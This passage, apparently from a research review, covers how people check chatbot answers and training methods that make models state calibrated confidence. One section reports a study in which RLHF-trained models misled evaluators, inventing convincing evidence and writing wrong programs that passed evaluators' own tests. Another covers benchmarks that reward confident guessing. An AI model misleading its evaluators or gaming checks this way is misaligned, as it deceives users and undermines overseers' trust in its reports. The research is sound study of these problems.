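Not opening a source matters more if sources often don't support the answers that cite them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told six models to cite their sources for news questions, and between 85% and 98% of the answers included at least one link. Someone still has to read the linked page to find out whether it supports the claim.

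Journalists did this on a large scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters that ran the audit with the BBC. They judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The table covers the main sample of 2,709 answers from free consumer versions of the assistants, as described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

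| Type of problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% |

The average for sourcing combines very different results for different products. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 72% of answers from Google's Gemini had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

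A sourcing issue could be a missing citation or a claim attributed to the wrong outlet, so the 31% is not the share of citations that fail to support a claim. The journalists also graded whole answers, so the audit shows that many answers had something wrong, but not how many of their claims were false.

Audits also go out of date quickly. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the later audit. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the 45% figure is no longer a good guide to current assistants. Even so, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted it that July.

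A newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more favourable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

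Readers can miss an error of that last sort even when they check the answer. A reader in Scotland who opened a page about the English rule would find that it matched the answer, and might not realise that Scotland has a different rule.

### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from German-speaking countries, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. When asked whether they had encountered one, 68% said they had, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

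People can report only the errors they recognised. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", and almost any user could reasonably say the same. Of those who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, which would not help them spot a wrong date in an otherwise good answer.

When Ryser and colleagues asked participants whether they checked AI answers, 38% said they always did, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter of participants said they checked when a mistake would matter, for example in a university essay. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Others checked when an answer seemed strange or unclear.

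Checking an answer when the stakes are high and looking for strange claims are both sensible habits, but neither reliably finds the false claim. High stakes are a reason to check the whole answer, but they don't show which claim is wrong. Looking for strange claims picks out particular ones to check, but it misses plausible errors.

The 38% figure is probably too high. Some participants who said they always checked also admitted to relying on AI summaries without question. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and a quarter of the sample were students, who may have more reason than most people to check, or to say they do. The researchers also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

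Surveys about news have a similar problem. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many people said they verified AI answers, especially about health or politics. According to Press Gazette, the institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. PPC Land reports that those who click do so mainly to verify information or to learn more about the publication.

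According to iMEdD Lab, the same report found that 4% of respondents regularly click through from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. The 4% seems consistent with the 42%, because only 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The low figure therefore seems to reflect how few people get news from chatbots, and is not evidence that chatbot users click less than search engine users.

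Low public trust in chatbots can hide higher trust among the people who use them. Only 20% of all respondents said they trusted AI answers, but The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. Active users are also the people most likely to read a chatbot's false claims.

The gap between what people say and what they do is easiest to see for Google's AI summaries. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey by Ipsos for a publishers' trade body. In it, 34% of people said they would click on at least one link to a media site when a search gave an AI summary, and 26% of ChatGPT users said the same about a ChatGPT answer. Pew Research Center recorded clicks on the summary's sources in 1% of visits. The two studies covered different countries and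 kinds of search, and saying you would click on a link doesn't mean you would do so every time. Even so, a difference this large suggests that people overestimate how often they click.

### Looking for problems on purpose

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 American lay users to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies from a chatbot. Participants held 551 conversations on topics they chose, mostly related to their everyday use. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report any. On average, participants rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

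People who look for problems with a chatbot and find none have reason to trust it more, but only slightly more if they are unlikely to recognise a problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot makes serious errors on a topic, and would spot such errors 20% of the time. After finding none, they should still put the chance at 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or about 44%.

Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose because people treat a chatbot's replies as the product of deliberate reasoning and judge it by its performance and usefulness. Participants looked for bias as well as false claims, so the study does not measure how well they detect factual errors. But it gives little support to the idea that testing a chatbot makes people appropriately cautious.

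### Are people more careful in daily life than in experiments?

People might be more careful outside the laboratory, where mistakes have real consequences and they often know something about the topic. They might also be less careful, because nobody is watching them or giving them a button to press. Two more studies help compare the two settings.

In a user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, more than for any other system tested. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with a chatbot that showed them about 26 citations. They clicked an average of four source labels when the design hid the details until they clicked, and about one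 with each of the other three designs.

The table sets some of these rates beside those from earlier experiments.

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary | Clicking a cited source | 1% of visits |
| Ten questions to a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Pointing at a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| User study of ChatGPT's references | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
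| Eight factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | Opening a link | About 26% of tasks |
| One health question (Liao and Sundar) | Pressing an optional button | Nearly half of people |
| Thinking aloud with a researcher (Kim and colleagues) | Opening a link | About 64% |

People checked most when the tool was prominent or a researcher was watching. This fits the view that experiments overstate how often people check, although the studies differed in other ways too. Many experiments also used hard questions and made half of the answers wrong, which gave participants more reason to check than they have in most searches.

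The evidence that real stakes make people more careful is mostly self-reported, but an experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues gives some support. Even the 10 cents per question they offered made people ask the AI less and say "I don't know" more. The browsing data are also compatible with the idea that stakes matter, because they combine trivial and important searches. If 2% of searches with an AI summary were important, and people opened a cited source for half of those and for none of the others, the overall rate would be 1%.

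It is less clear that familiarity with a topic protects people from wrong answers. In Erdal's examples, users who knew the right answer caught the error. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot even when it was wrong. Feeling familiar with a subject may make people more confident without helping them catch errors.

Experiments therefore probably overstate how often people open sources in ordinary searches, but it is unclear whether people check the few answers that matter most to them. To find out, researchers would need to know what people opened after an answer, how important the answer was to them and which of its claims were false. As a first step, Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing people's survey responses with their chat logs.

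## Training models to state how likely each claim is to be true

Hiding or marking doubtful claims works only as well as the scores that identify them. Developers can try to improve those scores by changing what they reward during training. The usual rewards encourage models to guess and sound certain, but other rewards can encourage them to state how likely they are to be right.

In experiments on small models, such rewards made the models' stated confidence much better calibrated. One method, CURE, trains a model to give a confidence score for each claim in a long answer, but the scores still rank a false claim above a true one about a third of the time. None of the studies tested whether this training helped non-experts judge the answers more accurately.

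### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers compare and improve models using benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in an exam. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that a few extra tests for false statements will not change much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

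This kind of grading also discourages vague but true answers. A model that is asked when the First Punic War ended would usually get no credit for "in the 240s BCE", so naming a specific year would not lower its score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table shows right answers minus wrong answers.

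| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong (percentage points) | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Such errors begin when a model learns to predict text, and grading helps explain why they survive later training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for choosing the right date if a person's birthday appears only once in its training text. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this first stage, even if the text contains no errors.

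### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to deduct L points for each wrong answer. An answer with a chance q of being right then has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q)

This is better than the zero points for abstaining when q is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make abstention pay whenever the chance of being right is below a threshold t, the penalty must be

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

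Different tasks need different thresholds, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring rules affect whether a simple safeguard is worth using. With this safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The test used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models from 2025. The table covers questions that did not mention a scoring rule, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

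| | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but with a one-point penalty, it improved all four scores.

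Stating the rule made the models abstain more, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Training can make a model respond more strongly to a stated threshold. An earlier attempt at this failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a routine calculation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

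If half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives scores of 1 and −1, and a penalty of 9 gives scores of 1 and −9. After the division, the values are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

He and colleagues left out the division. They also shrank the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because very large penalties made training unstable. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

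### Rewarding an honest probability

Stating a probability for each claim lets readers choose their own threshold for what to check, while abstention applies one threshold to every reader. Given the same probabilities, the student making revision notes in the earlier example should check any claim with less than about an 83% chance of being true, and the museum writer should check any claim below about 99.4%.

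To train a model to state such numbers, developers need a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss for each stated confidence is:

| Stated confidence | Expected loss (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
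| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |

The Brier score is not enough by itself, because a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the best choice is to state p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

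Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic rule would teach the model to give absurd answers to hard questions. Its penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If a correct answer earns 1 before the penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

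Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets.

| | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
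| Area under the curve (1 is best) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Area under the curve | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence gave no indication of which answers were right. Its results match those of a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. The combined reward corrected much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy, though calibration was clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

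*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning aimed at confidence as the leading way to get more reliable responses. But Damani and colleagues' method gives only one confidence score for each answer, so a reader can't use it to decide which claim in the answer to doubt.

### Scoring each claim in a long answer

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train confidence for separate claims. With their method, CURE, a model first reasons about a question, then lists the claims it could make and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in three stages:

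1. The model learned the format from about 3,000 examples. A program had checked each claim in them against online evidence, and a larger model had corrected the confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewarded claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
2. The model then learned to give better confidence figures. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and the larger model corrected the figures in the answer with the worst Brier score without changing its claims. Training taught the small model to prefer the corrected version.
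3. Finally, the model learned to make more accurate claims. Each true claim earned 0.4 points and each false one cost 0.6. This reward applied only to the words of the claims, so that it would not disturb the confidence figures.

The rewards in the third stage work like the abstention penalty. A claim with a chance p of being true has an expected reward of 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6, so it is worth making only if p is above 60%.

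When the trained model answers a question, the system drops claims with a confidence below 0.8. It writes the final answer from the remaining claims and shows each claim's confidence beside it.

The model can also list a precise and a vaguer version of the same claim. One example that Liu and Wang used to teach the format is about the Haymarket Riot, a violent labour protest in Chicago in 1886. In it, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several has 0.95. The final answer uses only the second claim.

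The table compares CURE with the original model and with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accurate, detailed and relevant answers but does not train confidence.

| | FactBench | LongFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| True claims, CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |
| Area under the curve, original model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Area under the curve, CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

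Liu and Wang report a 39.9% relative improvement over L2RF on biographies. The share of true claims rose by 18.8 percentage points, and about a third of the claims were still false.

The confidence figures improved less consistently. Calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench but rose from 0.124 to 0.189 on biographies. Liu and Wang explain that the original model's error on biographies was lower because it gave low confidence to nearly all its claims about people, and many of those claims were wrong. CURE also didn't make the model better at giving true claims in biographies higher confidence than false ones.

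An answer can become more accurate by making fewer claims. Liu and Wang therefore used a fourth set of questions to measure recall, the share of a reference list of facts that an answer covers. They report that CURE's recall remained competitive with the original model's. Raising the confidence cutoff makes answers more accurate but less complete, and a very large penalty in the third stage made the model too cautious. Because Liu and Wang measured accuracy and recall on different questions, the results do not show how many true claims CURE dropped for each false one.

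Training confidence and accuracy together did not work well. When Liu and Wang added a Brier term to the reward for true claims, about 95% of the confidence figures rose above 0.9. On FactBench, the area under the curve reached only 0.62. As the model made fewer errors, high confidence was usually the right choice. The answers in each group also made different claims, so the rewards depended mostly on which claims were true and only slightly on how well the confidence figures matched them. The combined reward that Damani and colleagues used for short answers may therefore not work for long ones.

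An area of about 0.67 gives a reader only modest help. If an answer had seven true claims and one false one, a reader who checked the least certain claims first would check an average of 2.3 true claims before reaching the false one, compared with 3.5 if the confidence figures were random. The benefit could be smaller still, because Liu and Wang pooled claims from many answers. A model can do fairly well on pooled claims by giving lower confidence to claims on topics it often gets wrong, even if its confidence figures don't separate true claims from false ones within an answer.

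### Matching the model's doubt or the truth

CURE trains a model's confidence to match the truth, as judged by an automatic check. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* instead trains a model to express its own uncertainty. The researchers had a model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For each answer, they measured the share of the other answers that did not contradict it, then added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "certain" for above 90%. They trained the model on these hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

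The researchers scored how well the wording matched the model's consistency, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised their largest model's score from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions of the same kind, but its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%.

A model's wording can match its level of doubt and still mislead. If the model wrongly gives 243 BCE for the end of the First Punic War in 19 of 20 attempts, wording that matches this consistency would be "It is certain that the war ended in 243 BCE." The researchers acknowledge that their models can still be "confidently wrong". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that agreement between answers is a poor substitute for confidence, because separate answers often repeat the same error.

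A model's stated confidence can also match its average accuracy without reflecting its doubt about particular answers. A model that is right 80% of the time could, like Reader A, state 80% confidence in every answer, including those that change each time it attempts the question.

Some of the faithful answers would be little use to a reader. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This conveys the model's doubt but names only someone who probably didn't direct it. "Impossible" or "almost impossible" appeared in 54% of the test answers. The researchers used "impossible" for any likelihood up to 10%, so the model could call a right answer impossible just because it rarely gave it. Most people would find "I don't know" clearer than answers like these.

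No lay readers took part. GPT-5 did the scoring, and the researchers checked it by labelling two sets of 100 examples themselves. Almost all the training answers contained a single claim, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on partly correct answers.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, start from the model's doubt and then adjust it towards the truth. They had a small model answer each question several times, represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, and measured how much the meanings varied:

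entropy = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λ values describe how the answers spread across different meanings and add up to 1. If all the answers mean the same thing, one value is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the answers split evenly between two unrelated meanings, two values are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69.

Entropy is not a probability, so the researchers converted it into one with a method called Platt scaling:

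chance of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A × entropy + B))

They chose A and B to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. If A were 3 and B were −2, for example, an answer that the model repeats every time (an entropy of 0) would get a 12% chance of error, and an answer with an entropy of 0.69 would get a 52% chance. The first figure is above zero because some consistent answers are wrong, and the conversion can't show which ones.

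The researchers then trained the model to predict this chance for a finished answer, so that it would no longer need repeated samples. The reward was highest for predictions within 5 percentage points of the target. They compared this method with training on a Brier score alone, testing on factual questions like those in the training data and on school maths problems, which were new to the model.

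| | Original model | Brier reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** | | | |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Area under the curve (1 is best) | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| **Maths problems** | | | |
| Calibration error | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Area under the curve | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The entropy reward greatly improved calibration, especially on maths, but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the Brier reward did. It could help a reader judge whether an answer is safe enough to use, but not choose which answers to check any better than the Brier reward could. The scores again applied to whole answers. GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and the researchers report no test with human readers.

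### Turning a score into words

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's answers so that the wording matches a corrected confidence score, without retraining the model that wrote them. "Retrieval" here means searching for suitable phrases, not evidence, so the system does not check any facts.

The system first estimates confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 answers. It then corrects the estimate with Platt scaling, which the researchers fitted to the first 30% of the questions in each set. Finally, it looks up the five phrases that best match the corrected estimate, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

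Because readers interpret the same phrase differently, the researchers describe each phrase by a range of interpretations instead of one number. They use a *beta distribution* with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger α + β means closer agreement between readers. A phrase with α = 6 and β = 4 has an average of 60% and a wide spread, while one with α = 60 and β = 40 has the same average and a much narrower spread. The second phrase would be the safer choice for expressing 60%, because fewer readers would take it to mean something very different.

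Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open models and three sets of questions. When it used agreement between answers as the starting estimate, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. It also did better than telling the models to hedge.

These results depend on three small language models' judgements of how confident each answer sounded. The same models had rated the phrases in the system's list and were among the five that answered the questions. The reduction in error may therefore partly show that these models interpret the same phrases consistently. Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' judgements with the human ratings of hedged sentences that Tao and colleagues had collected, but report no test in which people read the rewritten answers and decided what to believe.

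### Why better scores might not help readers

An accurate score helps only readers who can act on it. Steyvers and colleagues found that matched wording helped readers judge the model's answers but did not make the readers' own answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues found that confidence marks did not improve decisions either, but those scores came from a model without special training, and better scores might have produced a different result.

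The training rewards also count every error equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. A model that is accurate about harmless details could get a good average Brier score even if it is overconfident about a few dangerous ones. Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model trained to follow one would often have to guess how much an error matters.

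Another problem is that the answers or evidence used to judge claims during training can be unreliable. If many websites repeat a false claim, a program that checks claims online may mark it as true, and the model may learn to be confident about it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* finds that incomplete or disputed reference answers can substantially distort estimates of calibration.

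A direct test would show non-experts the same partly correct answers with confidence figures from a model before and after training, and ask them to judge every claim. It could also let some of them look up a few claims, to see whether the better figures helped them choose false claims to check. The test would measure how much readers' judgments improve when the model's scores improve. Some researchers reward a model for how well readers judge its answers, so that they don't rely on the scores alone.

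## Training models on how readers respond

The rewards in the previous section depend on the model's own confidence figures. A developer can instead reward a model when people who read its answer end up with accurate beliefs. This reward reflects everything in the answer that affects readers, including its tone, its length and where it hedges.

In three projects from 2024, researchers trained models with simulated readers, and the training also helped real people judge the models' answers. But rewarding a model when readers approve of its answers can make its errors more convincing.

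### Accurate beliefs or approval

Suppose a reader finishes an answer and gives each of its N claims a probability bᵢ of being true. As before, dᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Two possible rewards are:

belief reward = −(1/N) Σ (bᵢ − dᵢ)²

approval reward = (1/N) Σ bᵢ

The belief reward is the negative of the reader's Brier score. The approval reward is based on the assumption that people like an answer more when they believe more of it, though real approval also depends on things like style. More importantly, only the belief reward's formula includes dᵢ, the truth of the claim.

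The table applies both rewards to four versions of the reply about the First Punic War.

| Version of the reply | Reader's confidence | Approval reward (1 is best) | Belief reward (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong end date | 90% in all eight claims | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Wrong end date, more polished | 98% in all eight claims | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Wrong end date, marked as doubtful | 90% in seven claims, 40% in the date | 0.84 | −0.03 |
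| Correct end date | 90% in all eight claims | 0.90 | −0.01 |

The approval reward favours the polished version and ranks the one with the doubtful date last. It gives the wrong and right dates the same score. The belief reward ranks the correct reply first and the marked one second.

If developers scored only the claims in the answer, a model could score well by stating obvious facts, such as that Rome is in Italy. Developers can prevent this by choosing the questions in advance, such as when the war ended, and scoring the reader's beliefs about those. An answer that leaves out the date then gets no points for that question.

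This version of the reward also shows when a doubtful claim is worth making. Let b₀ be the reader's belief in the claim before reading, b the belief afterwards, and p the true chance that the claim is right. On average, the reader's squared error falls by

(b₀ − p)² − (b − p)²

which is largest when b equals p. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that the war ended in 243 BCE, and dates that the model puts forward with this much support are right 40% of the time. Wording that moves the reader to 40% reduces the error by 0.09 on average. Wording that moves the reader to 90% increases it by 0.16, so leaving the date out would be better.

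### When approval is the target

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots on people's approval. People rate or compare answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people overlook certain errors, the reward model will tend not to penalize them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models on how readers respond makes their errors harder to catch. They trained two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

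The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. The researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

After training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers about passages. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

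| | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' errors after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

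Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain these errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards.

The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing evidence. It also contradicted itself less often, so readers lost one of the few clues that need no outside knowledge. Its programs were also harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

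Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models only for being right. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards. But the models' arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". A model trained only to be right may therefore give correct answers that readers have no good reason to believe.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the original code and casts doubt on how well the main results apply to ordinary RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. Chandna et al. estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all, so they could reward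 a persuasive argument but could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and full passages. They also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the passages and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have affected the original result.

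They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two experiments. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies also have to shorten long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article.

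The second argument fits non-experts well. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply about the First Punic War usually doesn't check it against a history book, so the rating depends largely on how the reply sounds. The shortened passages are harder to defend, because they can keep the model from finding the right answer, and then it can raise its reward only by arguing better. In ordinary training, a chatbot can often raise its reward by being right.

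The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It still shows that a model trained to satisfy a judge who can't check the facts may also mislead people who can check them but have little time. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

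### Simulated readers that must judge correctly

Having people read every answer during training would be slow and expensive. Wen and colleagues used 38,716 comparisons just to train their general reward model. The three projects below used language models as readers during training and people only to test the results.

The method closest to the belief reward comes from Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They first taught a small model to include statements of confidence in paragraph-length answers. They then trained it by repeating three steps:

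1. The model writes a paragraph on a topic.
2. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to estimate how likely each possible answer to a related question is to be right.
3. The model earns more if these estimates give the true answer a high probability.

The model cannot do well just by sounding confident, because a confident error leads the reader to a bad estimate. Vagueness also lowers its score, because a reader who learns nothing can't give the true answer a high probability.

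The trained model's paragraphs also improved the calibration of real people's estimates compared with paragraphs from models trained to be factually accurate, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific questions. Without further training, the model also wrote biographies with well-calibrated claims, though this was assessed with a simulated reader, not people.

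This project is the most relevant of the three to partly correct answers, because a paragraph can express different levels of confidence in different claims. But readers can become better calibrated and still, like Reader A in the first section, be unable to tell which claims are false. To find out whether readers can tell, researchers would need to ask them about several true and false claims from the same paragraph.

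In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on trivia questions. A "speaker" model wrote several answers to each question, and a simulated listener decided whether to accept or reject each one. Training then made the speaker more likely to give correct answers that the listener would accept, and less likely to give wrong answers that the listener would accept.

The listener responded to the whole text, so the speaker could learn to convey doubt through tone and level of detail as well as explicit hedges. After training, the models sounded more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also said "I don't know" more often, although the researchers had not directly trained them to do so.

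In a test of LACIE, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model without accepting fewer right ones. Many of the marks and hedges described earlier did worse, making people doubt right and wrong answers alike. But the people in this test accepted or rejected whole answers to trivia questions, so the result doesn't show whether they would notice doubt about one date in a longer reply.

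Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions to school maths problems that people could check easily. Training a model only to reach the right result can make its reasoning harder to follow. They therefore trained three kinds of model against each other:

- A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful prover" earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
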